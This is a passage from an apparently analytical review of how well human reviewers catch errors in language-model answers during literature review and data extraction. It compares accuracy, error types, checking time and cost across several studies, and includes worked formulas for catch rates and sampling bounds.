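A similar display gave better results when the researchers judged what people wrote. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, tested it with 15 students, most of them doctoral or medical. The display splits a sentence from a machine-written answer into claims and sorts excerpts from the cited papers by whether they support or contradict each claim. Clicking an excerpt opens the PDF at that passage. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can often open the evidence from that paper too.

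Each student spent ten minutes checking one claim with this display and ten checking another with a chatbot that had the same papers. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A doctoral student with relevant expertise graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the writer had used. The average grade for factual correctness was 4.13 with the display and 3.07 with the chatbot. For faithfulness to the evidence, the averages were 4.00 and 2.87. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

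Differences in the task may explain much of the contrast with *PaperTrail*. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave students one claim and required them to rewrite it, so they could not accept the original. The NASA researchers had a whole draft and could leave it unchanged. The students also didn't have to wait for evidence, because the team had processed it beforehand, partly by hand. They opened source passages a median of 20 times in ten minutes.

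The two studies' results may be compatible, because one measured the quality of the revised text and the other measured only how much the text had changed. Neither counted how many of the model's errors people caught. But given the students' results, it is hard to conclude from the editing scores alone that claim displays don't improve corrections.

### What academics do when they have doubts

Outside an experiment, researchers decide for themselves whether to check an answer. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), 16 academics used a chatbot of their choice, most often ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for research they had already planned. They thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered interview questions. The team did not tell them beforehand that it was studying verification.

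Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One of these six asked for a summary of a paper and saw that it named GPT-4, when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can process images. The participant accepted this because "it amounts to the same thing", but checked where the paper's data came from, which mattered for the task. That is reasonable when the summary is for one's own use, but in a survey of which models researchers use, the same decision would record the wrong model.

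Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that these postponed checks may never happen. The risk is particularly high when a reviewer's answers go straight into a table, because a later reader may assume that someone has already checked them.

People became suspicious of answers that clashed with what they knew about the subject and checked them, but familiar ideas and names could reassure them into accepting others. One person recognised the term "intersectionality" and planned to build on the suggestion without checking it further at that point. People who had a model summarise a paper they had not read often accepted the summary unchecked.

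Even participants who did check could be misled. One asked a chatbot for sources three times and got invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for the model's wording and found nothing because the model had paraphrased the text. Another, who did not want systematic reviews, discarded a paper that looked relevant because a search tool had wrongly labelled it as one.

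A participant who had received inaccurate quotations before checked one of four new quotations. The model had made it by joining parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph. The participant still considered it correct and did not check the other three. That one check was enough to restore the participant's trust, although it was little evidence that the other quotations were accurate.

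These 16 people may not be typical, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. The method also misses many decisions not to check, because people often make them quickly and don't mention them.

#### When the reference is what they want

Researchers check references when they are looking for papers. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, observed 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, exploring the literature with Elicit and other tools. Eight of them checked author names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. Few of the NASA scientists checked references unprompted. They had asked about the content of their own papers, so a reference at the end of an answer probably seemed unimportant.

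All 15 researchers also judged sources by shortcuts, such as whether they knew the authors or how often others had cited the paper. A familiar name can suggest that a paper is reliable, but it doesn't show that the model described the paper correctly. One participant said of an irrelevant reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Looking up the title would not have revealed this.

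In interviews for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), four participants found it difficult to tell whether a summary was accurate when its claims didn't link to the source passages. Another had seen so many invented sources that they stopped using AI to find literature.

### What expertise contributes

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the wrong detail, recognise that it is wrong, and then reject or correct it. Let *l* be the chance that the reviewer looks, *k* the chance that a reviewer who looks recognises the error, and *a* the chance that a reviewer who recognises it acts. The catch rate is then

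$$c = l \times k \times a$$

Suppose an answer misdescribes a paper's method. To use made-up numbers, an expert might have a 90% chance each of looking at the claim, recognising the error and acting on it, which gives a catch rate of 73%. A newcomer might look half the time, recognise the error in 40% of those cases and have the same 90% chance of acting, which gives a catch rate of 18%. The NASA scientists' comments show why the chances of looking (*l*) and recognising (*k*) should both be higher for experts. They knew what the paper was about, so they noticed when an answer described it wrongly and could explain the mistake.

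More expertise would hardly help reviewers catch a false DOI, because anyone who looks it up can see that it leads to the wrong paper. So *k*, the chance of recognizing the error after looking, is close to 100% for both reviewers. If each of them looks only 10% of the time and acts on 90% of the errors they recognize, both catch 9% of the false DOIs. A checklist that raised *l*, the chance of looking, to 80% would raise the catch rate to 72% for both.

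Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software compare references with digital libraries and check that cited pages and tables exist. Experts could then spend their time on misinterpretations and missed main points, which software finds much harder to detect. Both would probably still miss some errors. The leaflet paper's author would probably object if a model presented the practice-round kappa as agreement on all 200 leaflets. But if the model changed that kappa from 0.58 to 0.56, the author might well accept it, because the number is plausible and few people remember their own results to two decimal places.

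## Whether reviewed answers are more accurate than human work alone

Reviewers miss some of a model's errors, but people who extract data without a model make errors too. A research team deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to know how its answers, once checked by a person, compare with human work alone. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared the two within six ongoing systematic reviews.

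### Claude and a checker against two people

In each review, two teams extracted the same data from the same papers. In the human-only team, one person filled in the form and another checked it (Gartlehner, 2024, slides for the talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*). In the AI-assisted team, Anthropic's Claude filled in the form and a person checked it. The reviews covered subjects such as hospital infections, care for bereaved people and nerve blocks for pain after heart and lung surgery, and together included 63 studies and 9,341 data items. The AI-assisted teams used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which Anthropic has since replaced.

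Adjudicators then compared the two records without knowing which team had produced each one. Where the records differed, they checked the paper, decided who was wrong and rated how serious the error was. They called an error major if it could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. The table's breakdown by error type comes from Gartlehner (2025), a later version of the same talk.

| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
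|---|---|---|
| Items that were wrong | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted record was about as accurate as the human-only one, and perhaps slightly better. About 840 of its items, or one in eleven, were still wrong, and about 230 of those errors were major.

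The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. The intervals extend about 0.6 points either side of each error rate, the width expected if all 9,341 items were independent. But each paper supplied 148 items on average, and one confusing paper can cause many errors. In early results from two of the reviews, error rates differed more between reviews than between teams. The human-only team got 6.5% of items wrong in one review and 15.4% in the other, while the AI-assisted team got 5.5% and 13.6% wrong.

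The time saved also varied between reviews. The median time per study fell by 41 minutes overall, and from 113 minutes to 45 in a review on preventing tobacco use. In the nerve-block review, however, the AI-assisted team was slower, taking 85 minutes compared with 60 for the other team. Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

#### Errors that both teams made

The two teams agreed on 77.2% of the items, and the adjudicators checked the papers only when the teams disagreed, so a mistake that both teams made counted as a correct answer. Shared mistakes are particularly likely with omissions, because two people who miss the same figure in an appendix will both record "not reported", while two people who enter wrong numbers can easily enter different ones.

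The true error rates are therefore probably higher than 9.0% and 11.0%. The difference between them should stay the same, because a shared mistake would add the same amount to both.

The teams disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of items they gave different answers and neither was wrong. In one example from Gartlehner's slides, one team recorded a trial's results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other recorded them only for people who had followed the treatment plan. The instructions had not specified which to use.

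### Omissions, inventions and the 99% figure

Missed data was the most common error for both teams. In the AI-assisted record, it was about seven times as common as fabricated data. This fits the extraction tests in which models seldom fabricated data but often left data out.

Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values add up to 3.3% of items in both teams. About half of the AI-assisted team's advantage came from missing fewer items, and the rest came from making fewer errors outside the four types in the table. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, which is about patient records, suggests why a model might help with omissions. Someone searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention. A value the model has already filled in is easier to find.

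However, the AI-assisted record had more fabricated items, about 75 (0.8%) compared with about 47 (0.5%) in the human-only record. The extra 28 could have come from just a few papers, so they are weak evidence that checkers let Claude's fabrications through, though the checkers clearly did not remove all of them.

Gartlehner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the AI-assisted team and 98.9% for the human-only team. Positive predictive value usually means the same as precision, so a reader might conclude that 99% of the values in the record were correct. The other results rule this out. Let *T* be the share of all items for which the AI-assisted team entered a correct value. The team's sensitivity, or recall, was 89.4%. With an overall error rate of 9.0%,

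$$T\left(\frac{1-0.894}{0.894}+\frac{1-0.992}{0.992}\right)=0.09$$

The first fraction covers data that the team failed to extract correctly, and the second covers values it should not have entered. Solving for *T* gives about 71%. Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values made up another 3.3% of items, so about 96% of the values in the record (71 of every 74) were correct.

The gap between 96% sensitivity and 99% positive predictive value probably comes from how the study classified errors. If a paper reports a kappa of 0.58 and the team enters 0.85, the study seems to have counted that as a failure to extract 0.58, which lowers sensitivity but leaves positive predictive value unchanged. Only entering a value for something the paper does not report would lower positive predictive value. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026),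 a protocol for a similar study, defines the terms this way. The 99% figure is therefore evidence that teams seldom entered values for items the papers did not report, but it is little evidence of how often they entered wrong numbers for items the papers did report.

### How accurate people are on their own

The human-only team was a fairly strong comparison by published standards. It used one person and a checker, and its error rate of 11.0% was below the 16–24% that Gartlehner's 2025 slides list for that method in earlier studies. The slides also list 34–36% for one person working alone and 14–16% for two people who extract the data independently and then compare. Studies count errors differently, though, so the team may not have been unusually careful.

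Cochrane requires two independent extractors for outcome data, so Gartlehner and colleagues did not compare Claude with the strictest human method. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a 2006 comparison on 30 trials, in which one person with a checker made about 22% more errors than two independent extractors. (The article's text calls this a risk difference, but its table calls it a relative difference, and only the relative figure fits the ranges above.) If the same ratio applied to Gartlehner and colleagues' reviews, two independent extractors would have had an error rate of 11.0% / 1.22, or 9.0%, the same as Claude with a checker. This estimate relies on one small study, but it suggests that the AI-assisted team's advantage might disappear against a stricter human method.

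Experience seems to make little difference to how accurately people extract data. In another study that Mathes and colleagues describe, error rates were between 24% and 28% at every level of experience, although beginners generally took longer. The NASA scientists were better at noticing misinterpretations because they knew the papers, which is different from being experienced at data extraction.

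#### When a second person checks

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested cross-checking directly in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*. They recruited 100 participants, whom the trial's preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), describes as postgraduate students in their second year or above. The participants extracted data on harmful side effects from 10 drug trials and 10 trials of other treatments, then cross-checked the results.

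The students made errors in 64.7% of the drug trials and 59.9% of the others. Cross-checking lowered these figures to 44.9% and 39.5%, a reduction of about a third. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider using three extractors.

These rates are the share of trials with an error, not the share of items, so they look far worse than 9% or 11%. If each trial had ten items and errors were unrelated, a 9% error rate per item would put at least one error in 61% of trials (1 − 0.91¹⁰). If errors were spread evenly, Gartlehner and colleagues' AI-assisted record, with 148 items per paper, would have had an error in almost every paper.

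Human errors do not always change a review's conclusions. Mathes and colleagues describe a check of one Cochrane group's reviews that found errors in half of them. All the errors changed the summary results, but the people who did the check said none changed a conclusion. Another check sampled two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. It found an error in at least one of the two trials for 63% of the meta-analyses.

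#### Two checkers who start from the same answer

In the software that Kosuri and colleagues built, two reviewers check the model's answers on the same form without seeing each other's entries, and another person settles any differences. This does not reproduce independent extraction, because both reviewers see the model's answers.

If each reviewer misses 60% of the model's errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 36% of the errors. If they find the same errors convincing, both could miss 60%. Their agreement would then make the wrong answers look especially reliable, and nobody would send them to the person who resolves disagreements. Kosuri and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models' answers before review, so their results can't show how often both reviewers accept a wrong answer.

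### What the check itself adds

In both teams that Gartlehner and colleagues compared, a person did the final check on a form filled in by either another person or Claude. The comparison therefore shows what happened when Claude replaced the person who filled in the form. It doesn't show how much the checker improved Claude's answers, because the adjudicators received those answers only after the check, and the main results include no score for Claude alone.

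A 9% error rate after review could mean that the checkers fixed a small share of Claude's errors or most of them. Assuming they didn't make any correct answers wrong, they fixed a quarter of the errors if 12% of the unchecked answers were wrong, and 70% if 30% were wrong. If they fixed only a quarter, the team might do better to use the checking time for something else, but if they fixed 70%, nobody should use the unchecked answers.

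A figure for unchecked answers from another study cannot fill the gap, because the papers in that study were probably easier. In an earlier test that Gartlehner describes in both talks, Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten drug trials and got 96.3% right without a human check. The AI-assisted team got 91.0% right, so comparing the two would suggest that human checkers had more than doubled the error rate, from 3.7% to 9.0%. But Gartlehner notes that the ten trials were well reported, whereas four of the six live reviews also included studies that had not assigned treatments at random.

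To measure the effect of the check, researchers need to score the model's answers before and after it, on the same items. To learn whether people need the model at all, they also need a human-only team working on those items. Several newer studies have part of this design:

- Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, had two researchers extract data from clinical trials, half with help from LEADS, a small model trained for this work. They were right 85% of the time with its answers and 80% without. In a separate manual check, LEADS alone scored 66% on study characteristics and 57% on trial results. This suggests that the researchers corrected a lot of its mistakes, but the samples were different.
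- *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* timed the model alone, the model with a human check, and people alone. Its accuracy figures, however, cover only the model alone.
- The 2026 protocol will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a checker with a human-only team on 100 trials. It will also score Claude's unchecked answers, but only as a secondary analysis.

In that secondary analysis, the researchers will look for Claude's errors only among the items on which the two final records disagree, so they could miss errors that the checker corrected. Suppose Claude gives the leaflet paper's kappa as 0.85, the checker corrects it to 0.58, and the human-only team also records 0.58. The final records agree, so the analysis would leave out the item. The researchers need to count successful corrections to study human review, so they would have to compare Claude's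 original answers with the final record on every item.

#### A three-way comparison on patient records

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports results for people alone, an AI system alone, and people working with the system. The task was to extract facts from eye patients' medical records rather than scientific papers.

| | People alone | AI alone | AI with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
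| Basic questions, such as the date of surgery | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
| Advanced questions, such as complications after surgery | 78.9% | 92.6% | 95.6% |

Human review reduced the system's error rate on the advanced questions from 7.4% to 4.4%, a net reduction of about 40%. On the basic questions, the net reduction was about 70%. Most of the improvement over people working alone still came from the AI, which was more accurate than they were even without review.

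A team would hope to see this pattern with papers too, but medical records probably favour the AI more than papers do. A patient can have notes from many visits, and people overlooked complications when they had a lot of notes to search. A paper is shorter, and its difficulties are more often in tables, definitions and what the authors left unsaid.

### Judgments about risk of bias

Many questions about papers need more than a number as an answer. Systematic reviewers, for instance, assess each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. Patients who know they are receiving the new treatment, for example, may report feeling better for that reason alone.

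Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, measured how much human review improves risk-of-bias judgments. They built TRoB-1 by training Google's Gemma 2, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on 4,321 earlier assessments. They tested it on 161 judgments about 24 trials published in 2025. Each judgment rated the risk of bias as low, unclear or high.

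Two clinicians worked through all 161 separately. For each, the clinician picked the relevant passage from the paper, and TRoB-1 returned a judgment, a quotation and a short explanation. The clinician then accepted or changed the judgment. Because the clinicians could pick different passages, the model sometimes gave them different answers.

| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's judgments that were correct | 119 (73.9%) | 118 (73.3%) |
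| Wrong judgments that the clinician corrected | 13 of 42 | 18 of 43 |
| Correct judgments that the clinician made wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct after review | 132 (82.0%) | 136 (84.5%) |

Review clearly helped, but the two clinicians fixed only 31% and 42% of the wrong judgments, and between 15% and 18% of the final judgments were still wrong. This resembles the CSIRO experiment, in which people who saw a model's explanation caught about 41% of its errors and rejected only 2% of its correct answers. The clinicians also saw an explanation, which may have made them reluctant to overrule the model, but the study can't establish that because it had only two clinicians and no group that worked without explanations.

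It also had no clinicians judging the trials without TRoB-1, so it is unclear whether the model made them more or less accurate. The closest comparison is with the two experts who set the reference standard. They agreed on 149 of the 161 judgments before discussing their differences, so each matched the final standard at least 92.5% of the time. That is well above the clinicians' 82.0% and 84.5%, but the comparison favours the experts because the standard came from their own answers, they had more than ten years' experience teaching the subject, and they could consult trial protocols and registries.

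A newer general model also did poorly on this kind of question. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* tested GPT-5-mini on 128 studies of the health effects of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. People had already picked out the relevant passages. The model's ratings exactly matched the reference standard 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for human reviewers. Its kappa was only 0.20, so chance could account for much of its agreement. A checker who fixed 40% of the model's errors and introduced no new ones would still leave 21% of the ratings wrong.

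Risk-of-bias ratings are also a less reliable reference than a number in a table. Li, Chen and colleagues used an older version of Cochrane's assessment tool partly because even experienced reviewers often disagree when they use the newer one. A reviewer who changes a model's rating may hold a different but defensible view. The letter *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* raises the question of how much time a team could save by using the model as one of two independent assessors, with people settling the differences. The human assessor would then form a judgment before seeing the model's, which would avoid the anchoring that TRoB-1's clinicians may have experienced.

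### Whole papers and retrieved passages

Gartlehner advises teams to choose a model that can process the whole PDF, and Claude worked from complete papers. A RAG system that retrieves only part of each paper can also miss the relevant passage, such as the leaflet paper's Appendix B.

The earlier estimate of *T* gives a rough idea of how much this could raise the error rate. The AI-assisted team entered a correct value for about 71% of all items. If a search lost the passages behind 5% of those values and the checkers did not recover them, the error rate would rise by about 3.6 percentage points, from 9.0% to 12.6%. All the additional errors would be omissions, already the most common kind.

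Checkers can recover the lost values only if they have the paper. Gartlehner and colleagues' checkers needed it because they had to confirm that the data were complete. A reviewer who sees only the retrieved passages cannot notice a value that the search missed.

Retrieval can also improve answers by separating one result from many similar ones. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example from a lung cancer trial that reported survival for several groups of patients. When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the results in a single request, it left out 2 of the 12 rows and got only 55.6% of the survival entries right. A system that used the same model but retrieved separate passages for each entry got all the survival entries right. The example is a single table chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show that retrieval usually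 beats reading the whole paper. The system also flagged doubtful answers for people to correct, and its developers report that the flags caught most of the inaccurate ones.

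## What checking costs, and how reviewers decide what to check

A model extracts data from a paper in seconds or minutes, so human checking takes up most of the time in a reviewed workflow. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* compares three workflows on articles about cancer treatment. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed a custom version of ChatGPT on studies of substance use and of wellbeing programmes. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial in which five reviewers in Japan worked on articles about mpox, sometimes with a summary from OpenAI's o3 and sometimes without.

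| Average minutes per article | Model alone | Model and person | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 articles | 4.5 | 64.5 | about 240 |
| Sercombe and colleagues, 20 studies | 0.4 | about 13.4 | 36 |
| Ishikane and colleagues, 20 sessions | not timed | 27.5 | 34.5 |

The check took 60 of the 64.5 minutes (93%) with Claude and 97% of the time with the custom GPT. A faster model would therefore save little time. To save more, a team would have to shorten the check or check fewer answers.

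Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, who ran the Claude evaluation, timed a system they had refined on articles from the same four reviews. They report 117,889 extracted data points in their abstract. If these all came from the 20 test articles, each article had nearly 5,900, and an hour of verification per article left 0.6 seconds per data point. Even the four hours of manual extraction per article would allow only 2.4 seconds per data point, so the count probably includes many blank or repeated cells. Still, it is hard to believe that the checkers compared every value with the paper.

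Sercombe and colleagues' reviewers had more time for each answer. They had 13 minutes per study, and the paper's percentages imply about 39 fields per study, so they had about 20 seconds per field. That is enough to compare a sample size with the sentence it came from. But the custom GPT's most common error was answering "not specified" when the study did contain the information, which takes longer to catch.

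In the mpox trial, reviewers finished 7.9 minutes sooner with o3 after adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so the saving could be due to chance. o3 could also do little to speed up the work, because it received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, less than half of an average one, and the timed task included assessing the article and proposing clinical action, which reviewers did without it. An expert judged all 20 submissions accurate, so the trial can't show whether o3 made people miss errors.

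Gartlehner and colleagues found a saving of about a third across six reviews, which falls between the results of these studies. Such savings matter for a large survey. The reviewers who produced the human data for *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* needed about a year to extract data from 536 papers.

Cost comparisons often leave out the time spent checking the model's output. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) puts GPT-4o's cost at $1.17 per paper and manual extraction at $7.20, assuming 21.6 minutes of work at $20 an hour. At that wage, 18 minutes of checking would use up the whole difference. A 13-minute check like Sercombe and colleagues' would bring the model's cost to $5.50, cutting the saving from about five-sixths of the manual cost to about a quarter. Cheaper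 models barely change this. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), extraction with a single prompt costs at most about one cent per paper, equivalent to about two seconds of work at the same wage.

#### Checking every step of a search

Checking takes far longer when people trace how a system reached its answer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators audited 20 runs of AI agents that search the web and write reports. The runs contained about 8,800 actions and claims. At 10 to 20 seconds each, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours. The annotators worked independently over three rounds, so the whole audit may have taken 150 to 300 person-hours.

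The annotators were correcting a program that evaluates such runs, so their work could improve every later evaluation. They found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, 46% in the second and 4% in the third. The team apparently used the same 20 runs each time, so the program may do worse on new ones. But the example shows how a team can get more from expensive checking. A reviewer who notices that a model keeps missing appendices can change the retrieval step instead of correcting each answer.

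### The price of a caught error

Time per paper doesn't show what the checking achieved. If each answer takes *t* minutes to check, *N* answers take *Nt* minutes. With a share *e* of answers wrong and a catch rate of *c*, the reviewer catches *Nec* errors, so

$$\text{time per caught error} = \frac{Nt}{Nec} = \frac{t}{e \times c}$$

In Si and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, people with retrieved passages took about 2.5 minutes per claim and caught 54% of the model's errors. At those rates, catching one error takes about 46 minutes of checking when 10% of answers are wrong, and about 230 minutes when 2% are. At $20 an hour, each caught error costs about $15 in the first case and $77 in the second.

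Reviewers therefore spend more time per caught error when the model is better, because they read more correct answers between errors. The better model is still preferable, because only 2% of its answers would be wrong without any review. With a model that gets 10% wrong, this reviewer would leave 4.6% wrong even after correcting every error caught and introducing none. Whether reviewing the better model's answers is worth four hours per error depends on the error's consequences. It may be worth it for a drug dose in a treatment guideline, but probably not for one "yes" among a thousand in a survey of reporting habits.

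Reviewers can also use the formula to compare ways of checking. If 10% of answers are wrong, and the time per correct judgment reported in the CSIRO experiment is close to the time per answer, catching one error would take about 7 minutes with passages and about 10 with either the full PDF or an explanation. People read the explanations quickly but missed so many errors that, by this measure, explanations would be no faster than the full PDF.

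#### Correct answers lost along the way

The people who read passages in the Wikipedia experiment also rejected 21% of the model's correct verdicts. For every error they caught, they would reject

$$\frac{f(1-e)}{e \times c}$$

correct answers, where *f* is the false veto rate. That is 3.5 correct answers per caught error when 10% are wrong, and 19 when 2% are. If the team deletes rejected answers, it loses all of those. If somebody goes back to the paper for ten minutes over each rejected answer, the total time per caught error roughly doubles, to about 91 minutes in the first case and 432 in the second.

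Reviewers also get tired, and it is harder to stay alert when errors are rare. At 2.5 minutes an answer, a reviewer would check 192 answers in eight hours. With an error rate of 2%, about four would be wrong, and a reviewer who catches 54% of errors would find about two of them. If tiredness cut the catch rate to 40%, the reviewing time per caught error would rise from about 230 minutes to about 310, and the reviewer might not notice any difference. We can't tell from the timing studies how large this effect is. Ishikane and colleagues' reviewers reported no excessive stress, but each handled only four papers.

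### Checking a random sample

A team that can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. This corrects few errors, but it shows how common they are. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the checker finds no errors, the 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

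$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check a sample of 300 answers and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. One error would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. The size of the full collection hardly affects these bounds. At 2.5 minutes an answer, checking the sample takes 12.5 hours, while checking a collection of 10,000 would take 417 hours.

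Small samples reveal little about the error rate. If nine answers contain no errors, as many as 28% of all answers could still be wrong. Dividing a larger sample between questions creates the same problem. Three hundred answers spread evenly over 30 questions give only ten per question. Even if those ten contain no errors, the error rate on that question could be as high as 26%. The model could therefore have a high average accuracy and still fail on an important question.

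The calculation also assumes that the checker misses nothing. A checker who catches 54% of errors may find none in a sample that contains some, so the bound rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The answers should also come from many different papers. Checking 30 answers from each of ten papers saves time because the reviewer opens fewer PDFs. But one badly converted table can cause errors in many answers about the same paper, and a sample of only ten papers may not include such a table.

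#### A blind second coder

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives unusually full figures for such an audit. It reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the code that language models write, and its search ended in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts. A cheaper model removed full papers that clearly didn't qualify, and Opus read the rest and extracted the data. Kadam reviewed every decision. An engineer who was not an author and had not seen the model's decisions then recoded random samples.

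| What the engineer recoded | Sample | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 322 records | 91.4% |
| Whether a full paper qualified | 186 papers | 80.1% |
| All extracted fields | 139 rows, one technique each | 85.6% |
| Direction of a technique's effect | the same 139 rows | 79.1% |

The directions matter most because the review counts how many techniques improved the code and how many made it worse. Kadam therefore recalculated the counts as if 20.9% of the directions were wrong, the rate at which the engineer had disagreed with them. In the original data, 76% of rows showed an improvement in the quality the technique was meant to improve. The recalculated range is 55% to 82%. The lower figure matches a worst case in which every wrong row had been marked as an improvement (76.1 − 20.9 = 55.2).

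A majority finding still holds after subtracting the doubtful rows, but a rare one may not. Correctness got worse in 7.5% of rows, and since one in five directions is in doubt, all of those rows could be misreadings. A survey author can do this subtraction before choosing which counts to put in the abstract.

Kadam's own review changed much less than the engineer's disagreements would suggest. It corrected 4 of the 920 extracted rows, removed 11 of the 644 included studies for failing the criteria and 5 more as duplicates, and reversed no exclusions. Agreement rates don't show who was right, and some of the engineer's disagreements must have been mistakes or defensible readings. But unless nearly all of them were, Kadam, who could see the model's decisions, missed most of its errors. The blind sample is therefore better evidence of the error rate than the full review, although it covered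 far fewer decisions.

Kadam checked the most conspicuous claims, the numbers the review attributes to particular papers, more strictly than the rest. For each number, a script confirmed that a quotation containing it appears in the source. The vote counts need the ranges because they rest on the extracted directions, which are less certain.

### Letting disagreement choose what to check

A random sample treats every answer alike. If some answers are more likely to be wrong, reviewers can catch more errors per hour by starting with those. When a method flags a share *s* of the answers, and these contain a share *r* of the errors,

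$$\text{time per caught error} = \frac{s \times t}{r \times e \times c}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a method flags 100 answers, including 12 of the wrong ones. Checking only the flagged answers takes about 4 hours instead of 42, or 39 minutes per error caught instead of 230. But it catches only about 6 errors and leaves 14, including the 8 in unflagged answers, whereas a full check leaves 9.

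Systems often use disagreement to choose which answers to flag. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system that asks the same model for each piece of data several times and scores how often the replies match. It can accept high-scoring answers unchecked and send the others to a person. Repetition exposes errors that vary from run to run, such as a number taken from a different table row each time, but not errors with a fixed cause. For example, if Appendix B of the leaflet paper never reaches the model, the model may answer "no" all five times and get a perfect score.

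Using two different models helps more, but in the knee-surgery studies Gemini was fully right on only 11 of the 56 fields where GPT-5.2 was not. Comparing their answers would have flagged those 11, and the other 45 only where the two models' faulty answers differed.

For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), human reviewers first extracted every comparison, then GPT-4 checked their entries against the papers, and a person settled any conflicts. The reviewers couldn't anchor on the model's answers because they hadn't seen them. But people still do all the original extraction, so this method improves accuracy without saving time.

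Questions that are hard for software seem to be hard for people too. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested a commercial-style review platform called ISLaR and found that human reviewers had disagreed with each other on 61% of the items where the platform made extraction errors. A team that already has two people's answers for some papers could use their disagreements to find questions that need closer checking. This would not have flagged the other 39% of the errors, which were on items where the reviewers had agreed.

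### Automatic checkers

Software can also flag answers by comparing them with evidence. The simplest version searches the paper for the model's quotation. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) describes a system that extracts relations from climate papers, checks that each has a permitted form, and then searches for its quotation. A small language model judges the relations that remain. Extraction costs around $200 per 1,000 papers, and these checks add about 1%. The system sent 27,900 relations to the language model, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 78 hours.

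Such a search doesn't test whether the quotation supports the answer. Other checkers look up references or judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and their accuracy varies much more.

#### Looking up references

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker that searches the web and scholarly databases for each reference, then compares the title, authors and other details. They tested it on 467 invented or incorrect references from real manuscripts and 2,889 genuine ones. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested a similar system, CiteTracer, on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. That collection has no genuine references, so CiteTracer's false-alarm figure comes from a separate test on genuine references in specially made PDFs.

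| Checker | Bad references flagged | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2, on the same references | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |
| CiteTracer | 929 of 957 (97%) | 69 of 1,015 (7%), in the separate test |

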